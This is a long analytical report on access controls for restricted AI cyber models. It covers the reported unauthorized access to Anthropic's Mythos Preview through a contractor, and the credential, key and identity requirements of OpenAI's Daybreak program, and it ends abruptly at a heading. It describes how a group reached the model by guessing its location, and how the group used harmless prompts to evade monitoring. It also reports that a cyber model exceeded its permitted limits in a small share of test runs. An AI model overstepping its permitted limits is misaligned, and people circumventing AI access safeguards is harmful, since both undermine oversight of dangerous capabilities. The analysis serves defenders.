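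Knowing a model's address should not be enough to use it. Developers publish the addresses of their public models, which is safe because the service checks each caller's credential and permissions. If finding Mythos Preview was the last obstacle for someone with a contractor's account, the system was probably relying on secrecy where it needed a permission check. Shane Fry, the technology chief at RunSafe Security, made a similar point in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026), and said the users reportedly only had to change a model name.

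This weakness may have been confined to the vendor's side. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* cites unnamed people who said the activity seemed to involve an external development platform, not Anthropic's production API. That is consistent with Anthropic's statement about a vendor environment, and the API used by Glasswing partners may have checked permissions properly.

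### The contractor's own access or stolen credentials

Accounts of the incident differ over whose access the group used and how the group obtained it. According to the passage on Slashdot, the contractor was Bloomberg's source, and the group relied on permission that this person legitimately held. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* and SiliconANGLE refer to the credentials of a group member who worked as a contractor. This is compatible with Bloomberg's wording, since a member can use or lend their own credentials.

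Other accounts suggest a break-in. PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview*, a security company's blog post, refers to "compromised contractor credentials", which would normally mean they were stolen. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* describes the group as exploiting shared accounts and API keys. A specialist quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) also mentions shared credentials, which could mean either a login used by a whole team or one passed to friends.

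Bloomberg's version deserves the most weight because its reporters spoke to the person involved, while the other outlets mostly repeated its story. "Compromised" seems to be a stronger claim that emerged in the retelling. Still, Bloomberg's source had a reason to say "permission" rather than use a word that implied theft, and Anthropic has not publicly confirmed either version.

Device-bound and short-lived credentials protect against theft but do little to stop misuse by an approved user, so the remedies worth paying for depend on which of the two occurred. A company that read "compromised credentials" and bought hardware keys for all its contractors might have spent its money on the wrong problem.

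It is also unclear whether the contractor was still working on the evaluation in April. According to the extract on Slashdot, the person "performed contract work" and still had permission, while Hackread describes someone currently employed at a contractor. If the work had ended, the main failure was in offboarding, and closing the account promptly would have prevented the episode. If the work was continuing, the account was supposed to be open.

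It is also unclear how the other members used the model. Tom's Hardware reports that the contractor opened it up to them, but this could mean handing over a login, sharing a key or typing in requests for them. The first two are sharing in the sense used earlier. In the third case, only the contractor's account, and perhaps only the contractor's computer, would have connected to the model.

### What the group did with the model

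Bloomberg's source said the group wanted to play with new models, not cause havoc. Its members had not given Mythos Preview any cybersecurity prompts and had tried tasks such as building simple websites. No outlet has reported a cyberattack resulting from this access.

The same source said the group also chose harmless tasks to avoid detection by Anthropic. This makes the choice weaker evidence of good intentions, because a group planning something worse might also begin with simple websites to find out whether anyone was watching. The source also said the group had access to many other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic has not confirmed this claim, but if it is true, the problem was wider than one model's launch.

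Anthropic has not confirmed the claim about prompts either. The National CIO Review's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic’s Mythos AI System* noted that the company had not publicly established how broad the access was, how long it lasted or whether the group found any vulnerabilities. Logs that included the prompts could settle the last point. Anthropic later began keeping all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, but no public information describes what the vendor's environment recorded in April.

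Some security specialists saw the case as proof that more dangerous groups had also gained access to the model. Lindner told Fortune that if a random Discord forum could reach it, China already had, but he offered no evidence. A well-funded intelligence service could plausibly repeat what the hobbyists did, but the hobbyists had a contractor among them, and not everyone who wants access can find one so easily.

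Tim Mackey, head of software supply chain risk strategy at Black Duck Software, suggested to SiliconANGLE that Anthropic had attracted this kind of attention because its marketing amounted to a challenge, like a hacking contest in which the prize is being able to claim access. That would explain why a group with no interest in attacks sought access and then spoke to a reporter.

### What a single news report can establish

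The live demonstration and the screenshots are fairly strong evidence that the group could use the model when Bloomberg spoke to its source. They are weaker evidence that use began on April 7, although the documentation Bloomberg viewed may have supported the date. They can't show what the group did at other times. The only public evidence that the group submitted no cyber prompts is the word of a participant who feared reprisal.

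Dozens of articles repeat the story, which can make it look better confirmed than it is. For example, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) draws on The Guardian, TechCrunch and the Financial Review, but the details it takes from them about how the group got in originally came from Bloomberg or Anthropic's short statement.

Anthropic's statement also covers less than it may first appear to. A company can truthfully say that its own systems were unaffected even if outsiders used its model for two weeks, because the model answers requests that arrive through a vendor's environment. A lack of evidence means little unless the logs were detailed enough to capture it.

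The case can't show how common this kind of access is. The group became known because a member talked, and people who had used the model for crime would have kept quiet. Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic had noticed anything before Bloomberg contacted it. Jake Williams, a member of IANS's faculty of security practitioners, assumed it had not. He called the lack of first-class detection "wildly irresponsible" if the model was as dangerous as Anthropic implied. The company's reference to "a report claiming unauthorized access" is consistent with his assumption but doesn't prove it.

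### Which controls would have made a difference

The table gives the likely effect of six controls under the two main versions of events. It assumes that the contractor had permission to evaluate other models but not Mythos Preview, as the need to guess the model's location suggests.

| Control | The contractor used or shared their own access | Someone stole the contractor's credential |
|---|---|---|
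| Shorter credential lifetime | No difference while the contract lasted | Shortened the access |
| Scheduled rotation | No difference | Shortened the access, unless the thief could also get the new credential |
| Hardware-bound sign-in | No difference to the contractor; made sharing harder | Stopped a thief with a password; no difference to one with an API key |
| Per-model authorization | Stopped the access | Stopped the access |
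| Network restriction | Stopped the access if the vendor's environment could not reach the model; otherwise perhaps kept out the contractor's friends | Stopped the access if the thief had to connect from an unapproved network |
| Usage monitoring | Shortened the access if it checked who was using which model | Shortened the access on the same condition |

Summer Fowler, another member of the IANS faculty, recommended short-lived credentials after the incident. If a thief had stolen a seven-day key and started using it on April 7, it would have expired by April 14, a week before Bloomberg's article. A one-hour credential would have cut the thief off on the first day. But the group reportedly got in on the first day too, so no practical lifetime would have kept it out. The contractor could also have renewed an expired credential as usual. Expiry would have helped against the contractor only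 if Anthropic or the vendor had tied it to the end of the assignment and the assignment was already over.

Rotating keys has almost the same effect. A vendor that changed its keys every Monday would have locked out a thief on April 13, six days after the launch, but it would have given the contractor a new key the same morning. Changing keys after the Mercor breach would not have helped either, if the breach revealed only a format for locations. Anthropic could have changed the format. Underhill's list of precautions includes addresses that outsiders cannot predict, which might have prevented the guess. This would have been a weak defense, though, because every legitimate user of an address knows it and can pass it on.

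Hardware-bound sign-in would not have hindered the contractor. It would have kept friends in other cities from logging in with a copied password, but the contractor could still have sent them an ordinary session token or run their prompts for them. Underhill recommends phishing-resistant sign-in for third parties, which is good general advice, but here it would have been decisive only if an outsider had stolen a password.

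Per-model authorization, which checks on every request whether the account may use the requested model, is the control that best fits the reported facts. A new model starts with an empty list of approved users, and an administrator adds people one at a time. Under this rule, a contractor who correctly guessed the location of Mythos Preview would have received an error message, as would a thief using the contractor's credential, regardless of how much the Mercor data revealed about Anthropic's naming habits.

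A developer may do without this control because evaluators often need to test new versions at short notice, and giving them access to everything in the evaluation environment saves an administrator from approving each one. The group's claim to have used other unreleased models would make sense if the contractor had such broad permission. The control would have let the requests through if Anthropic had approved the contractor for Mythos Preview. A list of approved companies would also have been too coarse, because every employee of an approved vendor would pass.

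Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio Technologies, was more pessimistic. He argued in SiliconANGLE that access controls are "a policy, not an architecture", and that policies fail. This accurately describes a rule that tells contractors not to look for other models, but it applies much less well to a permission check that the server runs on every request, because a contractor can't get past the check just by looking for other models. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* draws a more useful distinction between restriction through vendor environments and restriction through technical controls.

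The effect of a network restriction depends on where the developer places it. Anthropic or the vendor could have limited who could connect to the vendor's environment, for instance by accepting only connections from the vendor's office network. This would have stopped group members from connecting directly from home, but a contractor at work could still have connected and passed on other people's requests. Anthropic could also have limited what the vendor's environment could reach. Without a connection to Mythos Preview, nobody in that environment could have used the model, whatever their credentials. Fowler's call for tight separation between vendors suggests this second restriction. It suits a vendor that doesn't work on the restricted model, but a vendor that evaluates the model needs the connection.

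Monitoring only for dangerous prompts would have failed. The group said it had anticipated such monitoring, and a request for a simple website looks the same from an unauthorized user as from an approved tester. The combination of account and model was a more useful signal. It is unusual for a contractor assigned to other work to start using Mythos Preview on launch day, whatever they ask it to do, and an alert about that could have reached Anthropic on April 7. Fowler recommended logs that record which model a person used and why, as well as who gained access.

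An alert about unauthorized use requires a record of who may use each model, and a developer with that record could block the request instead of reporting it. Monitoring is more valuable for cases that authorization can't catch, such as an approved evaluator who lends out an account. Sign-ins from two distant cities within an hour, or far more requests than one tester could plausibly make, might reveal the lending. But if the evaluator typed in friends' prompts at a normal pace from the usual computer, the developer would have little to notice.

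## Hardware keys and identity checks for individuals in OpenAI's cyber program

A hardware key stops an outsider who has only a stolen password, though it would not have stopped the contractor in the Mythos case. By October 2026, OpenAI required every individual in Daybreak to use one. These individuals are mostly independent researchers and others who apply without an employer. They must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and prove their identity. According to OpenAI, they can apply only for Daybreak Blue, the lower tier, though a few have Red access as an exception.

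### From ID checks to hardware keys

OpenAI introduced ID checks for organizations that use its API in April 2025. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* reports that the check required a government-issued ID and each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. OpenAI said a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its rules. The 90-day limit presumably made it harder for a banned developer to return under a new company name.

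Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the identity check a "baby step". She told IT Brew that criminals can take over a machine that is logging in and hijack its credential, and an ID check doesn't prevent that. The check establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it a month later.

Trusted Access for Cyber, the program now called Daybreak, began as a pilot in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) described it as a framework based on identity and trust. Individuals who passed an automated identity check got fewer refusals in security work, while a limited set of organizations got more permissive models. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, it added higher tiers for users willing to do more to prove they were defenders.

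As the models became more capable and refused fewer requests, the accounts became more valuable to steal. In August, OpenAI warned its individual members by email that their access could make them "more attractive targets for threat actors". Liu quotes the email in *OpenAI Trusted Access For Cyber's GPT-5.6 Daybreak-Blue Defensive Cyber Security Model*.

In *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), published on April 30, OpenAI announced an optional setting for people at higher risk of attack, such as journalists and political dissidents, that replaces passwords with passkeys or physical security keys. OpenAI made the setting compulsory for some members of its cyber program from June 1, but still accepted passkeys stored in software. The requirement for hardware-backed passkeys came with the launch of GPT-5.6, according to IT Brief UK. Mitchell (2026) reported in July, in *OpenAI requires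 hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*, that members who missed the September 1 deadline would go back to default model access.

| Date in 2026 | Individuals covered | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Those using the "most cyber capable and permissive models" | Advanced Account Security, with software passkeys allowed |
| September 1 | All individual Daybreak accounts | Advanced Account Security with a physical hardware key |
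| October 1 | Individuals who already had access | The September requirement, with a later deadline |

The June rule left unclear whether it covered researchers who used ordinary GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals. In May, OpenAI had described GPT-5.5-Cyber as the most permissive of three levels of access, but had also said that defenders with increased access needed phishing-resistant sign-in. The August announcement settled the question by covering every individual account.

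In August, OpenAI's troubleshooting page listed September 1 as the deadline. The current version lists October 1, with no reason for the change. The deadline applies only to existing users, because new applicants have to meet the requirement before they can start the identity check.

None of these dates applied to organizations, which could instead attest that their single sign-on resisted phishing. OpenAI's pages limit the rule to individuals, although Yubico (2026), which makes YubiKey hardware keys, announced on September 1 that the rule covered all members of the program.

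### How a hardware-backed passkey resists phishing

Users reveal a password when they sign in, so a fake page can collect it. A passkey lets them prove they hold a secret without revealing it. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys*, OpenAI's setting follows FIDO2 and WebAuthn, the standards that Google, Microsoft and GitHub also use.

When a user registers a hardware key with a site, the device creates a pair of mathematically linked keys for that site alone. It sends the public key to the site and keeps the private key in its own chip. The private key can sign a message. The public key can check the signature but can't produce one. Signing in then works as follows:

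1. The site sends the browser a challenge, which is a long random value that it uses only once.
2. The browser combines the challenge with the address of the site it is really connected to, and asks the hardware key for a signature.
3. The device looks for a private key registered to that address. The user touches the device and, if required, enters a PIN.
4. The device signs data that covers both the challenge and the address, and the browser returns the signature.
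5. The site checks the signature with the stored public key, and confirms that the challenge and the address are its own.

An email might take a researcher to chatgpt-login.example, a perfect copy of OpenAI's sign-in page. Even if the researcher is fooled, nothing they could type into the page would help the attacker. The attacker's server can request a genuine challenge from OpenAI and pass it to the researcher's browser, but the browser reports the fake address, and the device has no private key for that address. Even if the device did sign, OpenAI would reject the signature because it would cover the wrong address.

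Because each challenge is used only once, an attacker also can't reuse a recorded signature, and a thief who copied OpenAI's database would find only public keys. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standards, adds in *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* that nobody can copy or extract the credential remotely. To use it, an attacker needs the device itself or control of a computer where the user signs in.

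### Attestation and synced passkeys

A valid signature shows that someone has the right private key, but not where the key is stored. A program could imitate a hardware key and keep the private key in an ordinary file. OpenAI uses attestation at registration to rule this out.

The manufacturer builds a signing key into each device. Devices in a large batch normally share the same key, so it identifies the model and not the owner. During registration, the device uses this key to sign a statement that includes the new public key. OpenAI can check the statement against the manufacturer's certificate to learn the device's model. Some browsers ask for permission before sharing this information, and OpenAI tells users to allow it.

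The hardware key model must have current FIDO2 certification and must not let the private key leave the device. OpenAI lists two models that it currently doesn't accept, the TrustKey T110 and T120.

Like a hardware key, a passkey synced to a phone resists phishing because the phone uses it only for the right web address. It fails OpenAI's requirement because its private key exists in more than one place, so someone who takes over the cloud account that syncs it may be able to restore it on another phone. A passkey saved on a computer doesn't meet the requirement either, even if it never leaves that computer.

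Users may keep other passkeys on the account, and a synced one can serve as the second sign-in method that the setting requires. During setup, users choose which hardware keys to use for Daybreak in a separate step from registering sign-in methods. This suggests that the service can prompt for the hardware key specifically, but OpenAI's instructions don't explain when it does. If the service accepts any registered passkey at sign-in, a thief who restored the synced one could sign in without the hardware key. A user can remove this risk by registering two hardware keys and no other passkeys.

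### Enrollment and everyday use

Applicants first turn on Advanced Account Security and register at least two sign-in methods, one of which must work across devices. They save recovery keys, which are codes for getting back into the account. The service then signs them out everywhere, which should also remove any intruder already signed in. From then on, the account doesn't accept passwords or codes sent by email or text message.

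The applicant verifies their identity only after that step. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* requires an original, physical, unexpired government ID that shows the person's full name, date of birth and photo. The applicant may also have to take a selfie. OpenAI doesn't accept scans, screenshots or digital driver's licenses. Each person can verify only one account or organization, whereas the 2025 rule allowed a new organization every 90 days. Trying to verify several can get a person blocked.

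Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes an ID check that connects a real person to the account and a passkey that protects the account at later sign-ins. Meeting both requirements doesn't guarantee approval, because OpenAI also reviews the application. The article reports that OpenAI considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device as well.

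Once the setting is on, sessions end sooner, and the user gets an email about each login and can view and end active sessions. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* doesn't give the length of a session, so readers can't compare it with the 12-hour limit at NIST's highest level. The setting stops OpenAI from training its models on the account's conversations.

### Losing a key or losing approval

A user who loses one hardware key can sign in with another registered method, but a user who has lost every registered method needs a recovery key. Each recovery key works once, and entering it starts a 48-hour wait before the user can finish recovering the account. A user who fears that someone else has seen the recovery keys can replace the set, which cancels the old ones.

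Recovery keys are bearer credentials, so a thief who finds the printed sheet could also start the recovery process. The two-day wait is probably meant to give the real owner time to notice and react. It also locks out honest researchers for those two days if they lose their usual means of signing in during an incident.

Support staff can explain the options but can't shorten the process. OpenAI says they can't reset a password, remove the setting or change the sign-in methods to get someone back in. A user without sign-in methods or recovery keys may lose the account permanently. These limits are harsh, but they also keep impostors from getting into an account by calling the help desk.

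Users can lose their Daybreak approval by switching off Advanced Account Security, removing their last qualifying hardware key or letting their paid plan lapse. Starting account recovery doesn't in itself end the approval. Users who lose approval keep their ordinary account and old chats, but OpenAI doesn't restore approval automatically once they fix the problem. Those who lost it because of their security settings have to verify their identity again, and OpenAI may turn them down.

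OpenAI can't tell a user who turned off the protections by mistake from an intruder who got into the account, turned them off and registered a new key. Asking for the ID again ties the account back to the person OpenAI approved, though the repeat check seems excessive for a user who just pressed the wrong button.

### The verification error

OpenAI's identity checks have also gone wrong. By August, OpenAI had posted a notice saying it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts. It apologized for what it called "our error" and emailed the affected users, asking them to reapply under the current requirements with no guarantee of regaining access.

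The notice doesn't specify the fault or how many people it affected. Removing access would make sense if the system had approved people without completing the check, but that is a guess. Hardware keys would not have helped in that case, because a key protects a wrongly approved account as well as it protects any other account.

The same page said that people who failed verification could not retry or appeal. The current page says they can try again if the system offers another attempt. Support still can't override or explain a decision.

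Two users describe their experiences in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*. The first had been in the program since mid-April under a work email address that wasn't eligible for Advanced Account Security. After support suggested a personal address, the user opened a new account, completed the ID check and got a message saying that the identity couldn't be verified or the account was ineligible. The limit of one verified account per person might explain the refusal, although neither the user nor OpenAI says so in the thread.

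The second user recorded the browser's traffic during the attempt. OpenAI's server listed the account as eligible before the check, but recorded the verification as failed after Persona reported the form complete. The user accepted that this didn't prove a fault, since the recording couldn't show what Persona had decided, and asked only whether the two companies' records agreed. Support repeatedly said it couldn't override the result. These are unconfirmed accounts from people with a grievance, but they show how hard it is for an applicant to tell a technical fault from a rejection.

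Some users can't enroll in Advanced Account Security because it isn't available for accounts that an enterprise manages or for email addresses on a domain that a company has claimed. Members of a ChatGPT Business workspace may also be unable to enroll, depending on how the workspace is set up, but OpenAI doesn't exempt them from the requirement if they hold individual access. They may have to contact support, open a personal account or get their employer to apply.

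### Objections to the hardware rule

Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* accepts that hardware keys improve security but lists several drawbacks, including the cost of buying and managing them, which covers shipping keys and replacing lost ones. This is a serious expense for a company with thousands of employees, but the rule applies to individuals, who need one qualifying key and would be wise to buy a second. OpenAI has arranged a discount on a pair of YubiKeys and accepts other makers' keys.

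Forrester also warns that the rule could shut out people who can't buy the keys in their country. Yubico extended its OpenAI bundle to 10 more countries, including Egypt, Mexico and Malaysia, on the day the requirement began. A compatible key from another supplier would also work. Forrester mentions users with limited dexterity or vision as well. The discounted pair includes a key that works by tapping it against a phone, which may be easier than plugging it in but won't suit everyone.

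The risk of permanent lockout is harder to dismiss, because support staff can no longer recover accounts. Users can make lockout unlikely by keeping a spare hardware key and the recovery keys in separate places. Those who don't may lose their account if they mislay a bag containing their keys, even if they can prove their identity to support.

Session theft is a more serious weakness in the protection itself, because a copied session token works without the hardware key. Shorter sessions limit how long a stolen token works. The login emails may not help, because the thief doesn't have to log in. Users can end all their sessions at once, but they may not know that a token was stolen. If OpenAI required step-up authentication before reducing refusals, the thief would also need the owner to touch the device at the right moment.

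Forrester links session theft to automation. If someone had to touch a key for every request to a model, a company couldn't run security tests overnight or build them into its software releases. But if one touch covers many requests, a thief can steal the credential that authorizes the later ones. Any service that keeps users signed in has this vulnerability, though Forrester calls it unique to OpenAI's case. A hardware key can't resolve the dilemma, because the program sending the requests can't touch the key. Automated work usually depends on API keys, which need protections of their own.

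As a more convenient alternative to hardware keys, Forrester suggests combining software passkeys tied to one device, secure syncing through a password manager, and continuous checks on the user's behavior. The first two conflict, since a passkey that syncs is no longer tied to one device. The continuous checks are the stronger part of the proposal because they could catch a stolen session that a hardware key would not detect, and they would work just as well alongside a hardware key.

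A post on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, objects to the ID check on the grounds that Persona stores users' documents and face scans, and that its business customers can retrieve the ID details through an API. Some of what the post says about how long Persona keeps the documents is guesswork. Still, a researcher who works under a pseudonym has reason to hesitate, and OpenAI doesn't admit individuals to the program without an ID.

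### Sharing and misuse by the key's owner

Hardware keys protect an account against people its owner wants to keep out, but they may not prevent the owner from sharing it. The owner may not even have to lend a key, because they could register a friend's key as the account's second sign-in method. Attestation would confirm that the friend's key was an approved model, and both people could then sign in from different cities. Login emails would not help detect the sharing, because they would go to the owner, who already knows about it.

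The FIDO Alliance argues that hardware keys make compromised accounts harder and more expensive to create and resell. This is convincing for accounts that criminals steal in bulk through phishing, but less so for approved users who sell their own access, because they can mail the key to the buyer. OpenAI forbids sharing and selling access, but it can act only after it discovers a violation.

The identity check is more useful than the hardware key against misuse by the approved user. OpenAI knows the name of the person it approved, and because each person can verify only one account, someone it expels can't verify another with the same passport.

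## API keys and organization access to OpenAI's cyber models

A company that scans its code for flaws every night needs an API key because nobody is there to touch a hardware key. It has to store the API key where the scanning program can read it. Defakto's *Tutorial* compares such a key to a password that works until somebody revokes it. Defakto sells an alternative to API keys, but the comparison is fair for any key without an expiry date.

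### How a key gets around strong sign-in

OpenAI requires organizations to enforce single sign-on wherever they use Daybreak Red, so employees must sign in through their company's identity system. A program with an API key can use the model without that sign-in. Any ordinary member of a project can create a key, according to OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*. An employee could sign in with a hardware key, then create an API key and paste it into a script. Anyone who copied the script could then use the model without going through the company's sign-in. Companies can reduce this risk with OpenAI's custom roles, which let them give people only the permissions they need.

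A stolen API key is useful even to someone who doesn't write software. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, accepts an API key in place of a ChatGPT login, and OpenAI then bases the user's access on the project the key belongs to.

Companies can keep a program's access separate from any employee's by creating a service account for it, which belongs to a single project. A nightly scan, for example, then keeps running after the engineer who built it leaves, but any copy of the key that the engineer kept also still works. By default, OpenAI lets a service account's key read and write everything in its project, and an administrator has to narrow the permissions afterwards.

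A thief with one key can also send many requests quickly. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* lists limits from 500 requests a minute for the smallest customers to 15,000 for the largest, and even the lowest allows 30,000 requests an hour. A scan that needs 200 requests a night could run under a much lower limit, which administrators can set for each model in a project. They can also restrict the project to the models it needs. A monthly spending limit is a weaker safeguard, because the thief can use whatever remains of the month's budget.

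### From application to first request

A company administrator must approve and submit an organization's application for access to Daybreak. Persona then verifies the business, and OpenAI decides whether it is eligible. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that asking applicants for identification and a professional purpose won't prevent all misuse.

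Approval for Blue doesn't include Red. OpenAI recommends Blue for most defenders, whose work includes reviewing code, analyzing malware and checking patches. Red is for authorized attacks on systems and for testing whether a flaw is exploitable. The switch to turn on Red appears only in the settings of organizations OpenAI has approved for it.

Daybreak stays off after approval. For API work, an owner of the API organization has to turn it on for a particular project. A project owner can add members and change many other settings but can't turn on Daybreak, so a team leader with only that role needs an organization owner's help to reduce refusals for the team. For employees who sign in to ChatGPT or Codex, a workspace owner grants access through roles. The two systems are separate, so an administrator withdrawing someone's access has to check both.

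The program must use a key from the enabled project, so a key leaked from another project, such as the marketing team's, won't give access to the restricted model. OpenAI's ban on enabling the default project also limits this risk. Administrators can add new employees to that project when they invite them to the organization, so its membership may extend well beyond the security team.

Some models also require a setting in each request. Requests to GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model, must set the field access_programs.cyber to "daybreak_blue", and requests to either of the current Cyber models must set it to "daybreak_red". If a request to GPT-6.1 Terra omits the field, the standard safeguards apply. Codex has an equivalent switch, which is off by default. These settings prevent accidents, such as reduced refusals in a program that only summarizes reports, but they don't stop someone who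 steals a key, because the thief can add the field to requests.

Organizations may use Daybreak only for their own security work. OpenAI allows tests of other people's systems with explicit authorization, but its onboarding rules exclude "externally offered security services", so a firm that sells penetration tests probably needs the separate partner program described in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. That program lets approved companies use the models in products and in work for clients.

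Changes to workspace roles take about 10 minutes to apply, and changes to project settings take about 15. If a key is stolen, an administrator should therefore delete it as well as switch Daybreak off, though OpenAI's instructions don't specify how soon deletion takes effect.

### Stricter controls for more dangerous models

OpenAI rates models under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for severe risks. A model can reach the High level for cybersecurity if it can develop working remote attacks that use previously unknown flaws, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*. A model at the Critical level can, given suitable tools and access, find such flaws and devise new attacks on many strongly defended systems with little human direction, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

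International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber is rated High and GPT-6 Cyber Critical. The table compares the published requirements for organizations.

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red with GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red with GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | General-purpose, with reduced refusals on some | Specialized cyber model | More capable specialized cyber model |
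| Cybersecurity rating | Depends on the model | High | Critical |
| Approval | Blue | Red, which covers this model | Red, plus approval for this model |
| Enforced SSO | Not among the listed requirements | Required | Required |
| IP allowlist for API requests | Not among the listed requirements | Not among the listed requirements | Required by default |
| Private Safety Processing for projects with ZDR | Not among the listed requirements | Not among the listed requirements | Generally required |
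| Maximum age of an API key | None published | None published | None published |

An IP allowlist lists the network addresses from which OpenAI will accept a customer's requests. If someone copies a key from the scanning server to a laptop at home, requests from the laptop fail. The allowlist doesn't stop malware that sends its requests from the server itself, and it is weaker if the company runs its scans on rented machines whose addresses other renters can use. Private Safety Processing is an extra safeguard for projects whose prompts OpenAI doesn't keep.

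The move from GPT-5.6-Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber is the clearest published case of a developer tightening access as a model's rated danger rises. Worse behavior didn't prompt the stricter rules. In OpenAI's tests without its usual safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber exceeded its permitted limits in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. However, the newer model can do more damage when the wrong person gives it instructions.

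But the rating alone doesn't determine the controls. GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model from which OpenAI developed GPT-6 Cyber, is also rated Critical. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had delayed Astra after it showed critical hacking abilities in testing. OpenAI released it widely on September 3 with stronger protections against harmful use. Anyone with a suitable account can use Astra because it normally refuses dangerous requests, whereas GPT-6 Cyber requires two approvals.

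Organizations with Red approval can also get reduced refusals on Astra. OpenAI's published rules require an allowlist for GPT-6 Cyber but not for this use of Astra. Astra may still refuse most requests for attacks, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in OpenAI's August test even after Daybreak Blue removed its outside filters. If Astra refused far fewer of them, the lighter controls would be hard to justify.

An administrator could also give an employee more access than intended. In most organizations, Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue. But OpenAI notes that in an organization approved for Red, a user with only Blue can get reduced refusals on Astra. An owner who assigns Blue to junior staff to be cautious may not expect this. GPT-6.2 Astra is stricter and requires Red to be enabled for the request.

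The separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber may also be temporary. When OpenAI launched the model in November, it planned to extend access to all approved Red customers over the following weeks, but its current instructions still require the separate approval. If OpenAI drops that requirement, the main remaining differences between the two Cyber models will be the allowlist and Private Safety Processing.

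### Expiry dates and replacement

Expiry dates are optional for OpenAI API keys. In OpenAI's *Projects*, the technical description of these keys, the expiry field is empty for a key that never expires. OpenAI's instructions for Daybreak organizations set no maximum key age or rotation schedule, even for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI could have private agreements with some customers, but the published rules don't prevent a company from using the same key for a Critical model for years.

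Anthropic temporarily limits keys for Defense Access, its lowest tier for cyber work, to seven days, which shows that a maximum lifetime is possible. Its published rule on key lifetime for that tier is stricter than OpenAI's rules for its most dangerous cyber model.

Shortening an API key's lifetime reduces how long a thief can use it. If a thief is equally likely to steal a key at any point in its life, the thief can use it for half its lifetime on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day key and three and a half days for a seven-day key. This estimate assumes that nobody notices the theft and that the thief can't get the replacement key.

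Companies often put off replacing an API key for fear of breaking the program that uses it. An administrator can reduce this risk by creating a second key for the same service account, giving it to the program and leaving the old key active. OpenAI records when each key was last used, so after the program's next run the administrator can confirm that only the new key is in use and delete the old one. For a nightly scan, a day of overlap is enough. If a monthly report uses the same key, the old key may look idle for weeks before it is needed again. Giving each program its own key avoids this problem.

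Overlap is suitable only for routine replacement. If a company suspects theft, it should delete the old key at once, even if that makes a scan fail, because the thief can use the key as long as it stays active.

### Short-lived tokens for verified programs

A company can also use workload identity federation instead of a stored key. A workload is a program and the environment that runs it, such as a scheduled job on a cloud server. The program proves where it is running and receives a token that soon expires.

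Suppose the nightly scan runs on GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs automatically from a company's code repository. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for GitHub Actions* covers this case. The process has one setup step and three steps that the software repeats:

1. An administrator tells OpenAI to trust identity statements from GitHub and links the scan's repository to a service account.
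2. When the scan starts, GitHub gives it a signed statement that names the repository and the version of the code.
3. The scan sends the statement to OpenAI, which checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the details match the administrator's rule.
4. OpenAI returns an access token, and the scan uses it in place of an API key.

The token lasts at most an hour, according to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*. A longer scan has to repeat the exchange. The company doesn't have to store an OpenAI key in GitHub, where it could leak.

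The large cloud providers can issue similar statements for programs that run on their servers. OpenAI describes the method for Amazon's cloud in *Configuring workload identity federation for AWS*, for Google's in *Configuring workload identity federation for Google Cloud*, and for Microsoft's in *Configuring workload identity federation for Microsoft Azure*. Google and Microsoft let a program request its statement without a stored long-term secret.

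Anthropic offers the same kind of exchange for its Claude models. Its software renews the token automatically before it expires, according to *Claude Platform documentation about Workload Identity Federation* (2026), a blog summary of Anthropic's instructions.

The access token is still a bearer credential, and an hour is long enough for a thief to send 30,000 requests at the lowest limit for Daybreak Red. A thief who controls the scan itself can keep requesting new tokens.

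A careless rule can also admit too many programs. If the administrator links the service account to every repository whose name begins with the company's name, an employee with no role in security could create a repository and use it to obtain a token for the restricted model. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* recommends exact matches and a separate account for each program.

Identity providers also replace the keys they use to sign statements. OpenAI advises publishing the old and new public keys together during the change, so that statements signed with either key still work. OpenAI keeps a copy of the published keys for 10 minutes, so it might trust a stolen signing key for that long after the provider withdraws it.

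Programs can also identify themselves with a digital certificate, but OpenAI doesn't check the public lists of revoked certificates during the exchange. If someone steals a certificate and its private key, an administrator can't rely on the issuer's revocation to stop the thief and also has to block the certificate in OpenAI's settings.

### Which measures are mandatory

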